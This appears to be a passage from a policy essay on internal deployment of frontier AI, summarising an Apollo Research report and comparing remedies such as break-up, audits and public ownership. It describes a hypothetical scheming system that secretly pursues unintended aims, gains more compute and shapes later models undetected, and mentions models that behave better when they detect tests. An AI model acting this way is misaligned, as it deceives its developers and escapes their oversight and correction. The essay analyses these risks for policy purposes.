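These errors come from treating the two readings as interchangeable, but there are good reasons to consider them together. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identifies one practice that could lead to either a loss of control or a dominant firm. The practice is *internal deployment*, in which a company makes an AI system available only within its own organisation.

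AI companies have a strong reason to keep a system that can do AI research to themselves, because it is worth more to them if competitors can't use it too. The leading company could use each model to build a better one and extend its lead, while releasing less and less to the public.

This could go wrong in two ways:

- The internal system may be *scheming*, meaning that it secretly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. If it does much of the company's research, it could gain access to more computers and influence the design of later systems before anyone detects it.
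- The system may do exactly what the company wants. The company could then build up economic and political power that outsiders do not know about, until it is strong enough to disrupt democratic institutions.

The two cases might look the same from outside for a long time, because legislators would see only that the company had stopped releasing its best models. The research model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face was also unreleased, so internal use can already harm outsiders. However, the attack is not evidence of a secret bid for dominance.

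The danger under the firm reading could also lead to the danger under the system reading. The commenter who discussed AI-enabled coups thought that a person who attempted one would make it much easier for misaligned systems to take power. The usurper would have to trust AI to do the work and could not easily have people supervise it.

Stix and colleagues recommend five measures to the companies. Developers would test systems for scheming before using them internally and have rules about which employees may use them and for what. A board and a separate team would oversee internal use. Companies would share information about these systems with selected employees and government agencies, and make emergency plans with governments. Testing for scheming mainly addresses the risk in the system reading, while limits on who may use a model mainly address the risk in the firm reading. Oversight and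 information sharing could help with both.

Existing law may already cover some of this. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them. For comparison with AI, they also looked at the regulation of dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and found that it often covers access and use inside an organisation. They add that many of their concerns would remain if governments nationalised the companies.

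Zuckerberg agrees that secret models are dangerous, and proposes that leading laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models during training. This would make it harder for a company to hide how far ahead it was. But if only the executive branch received these models, it would gain some of the exclusive access that worries Hadshar. She is also sceptical of a single national or international project modelled on the Manhattan Project. She prefers something like Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, in which a governing body would contract with several competing developers.

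Considering the two readings together makes the most sense before anyone knows what is happening inside a company. Once investigators know, the company and its AI system need different remedies. A test that finds no scheming in the model does not show that the chief executive can be trusted with it, and even a trustworthy chief executive may still be unable to control it.

### Five remedies

The table compares how five common remedies would work under each reading. Gradual disempowerment fits both readings. A break-up might even accelerate it, since more competitors would have a reason to automate first, while public ownership might slow it if voters still had real influence over the owner.

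| Remedy | Against a firm that gains too much power | Against an AI system with aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Weakens any one firm's hold on its customers and the state, but leaves its founders rich | Leaves each model's aims unchanged; rival models might check each other, but rival firms might also hurry |
| Audit | Can expose secret models, secret loyalties and misuse by executives, if auditors may see the records and report what they find | Can expose hidden aims, if the tests are good enough and the model does not behave better because it detects them |
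| Public ownership | Takes power from the firm's owners and gives it to the state, which may misuse it | Leaves the model's weights unchanged, but may allow more time for testing |
| Alignment research | Can strengthen whoever gives the orders, unless developers also train models to refuse unlawful ones | Addresses the problem directly, if the methods work on systems more capable than today's |
| Limits on AI personhood | Stop a firm from shifting its liabilities to an AI entity, but leave the firm's own legal powers intact | Deny the system lawful property and contracts, but would not stop one that could act outside the law |
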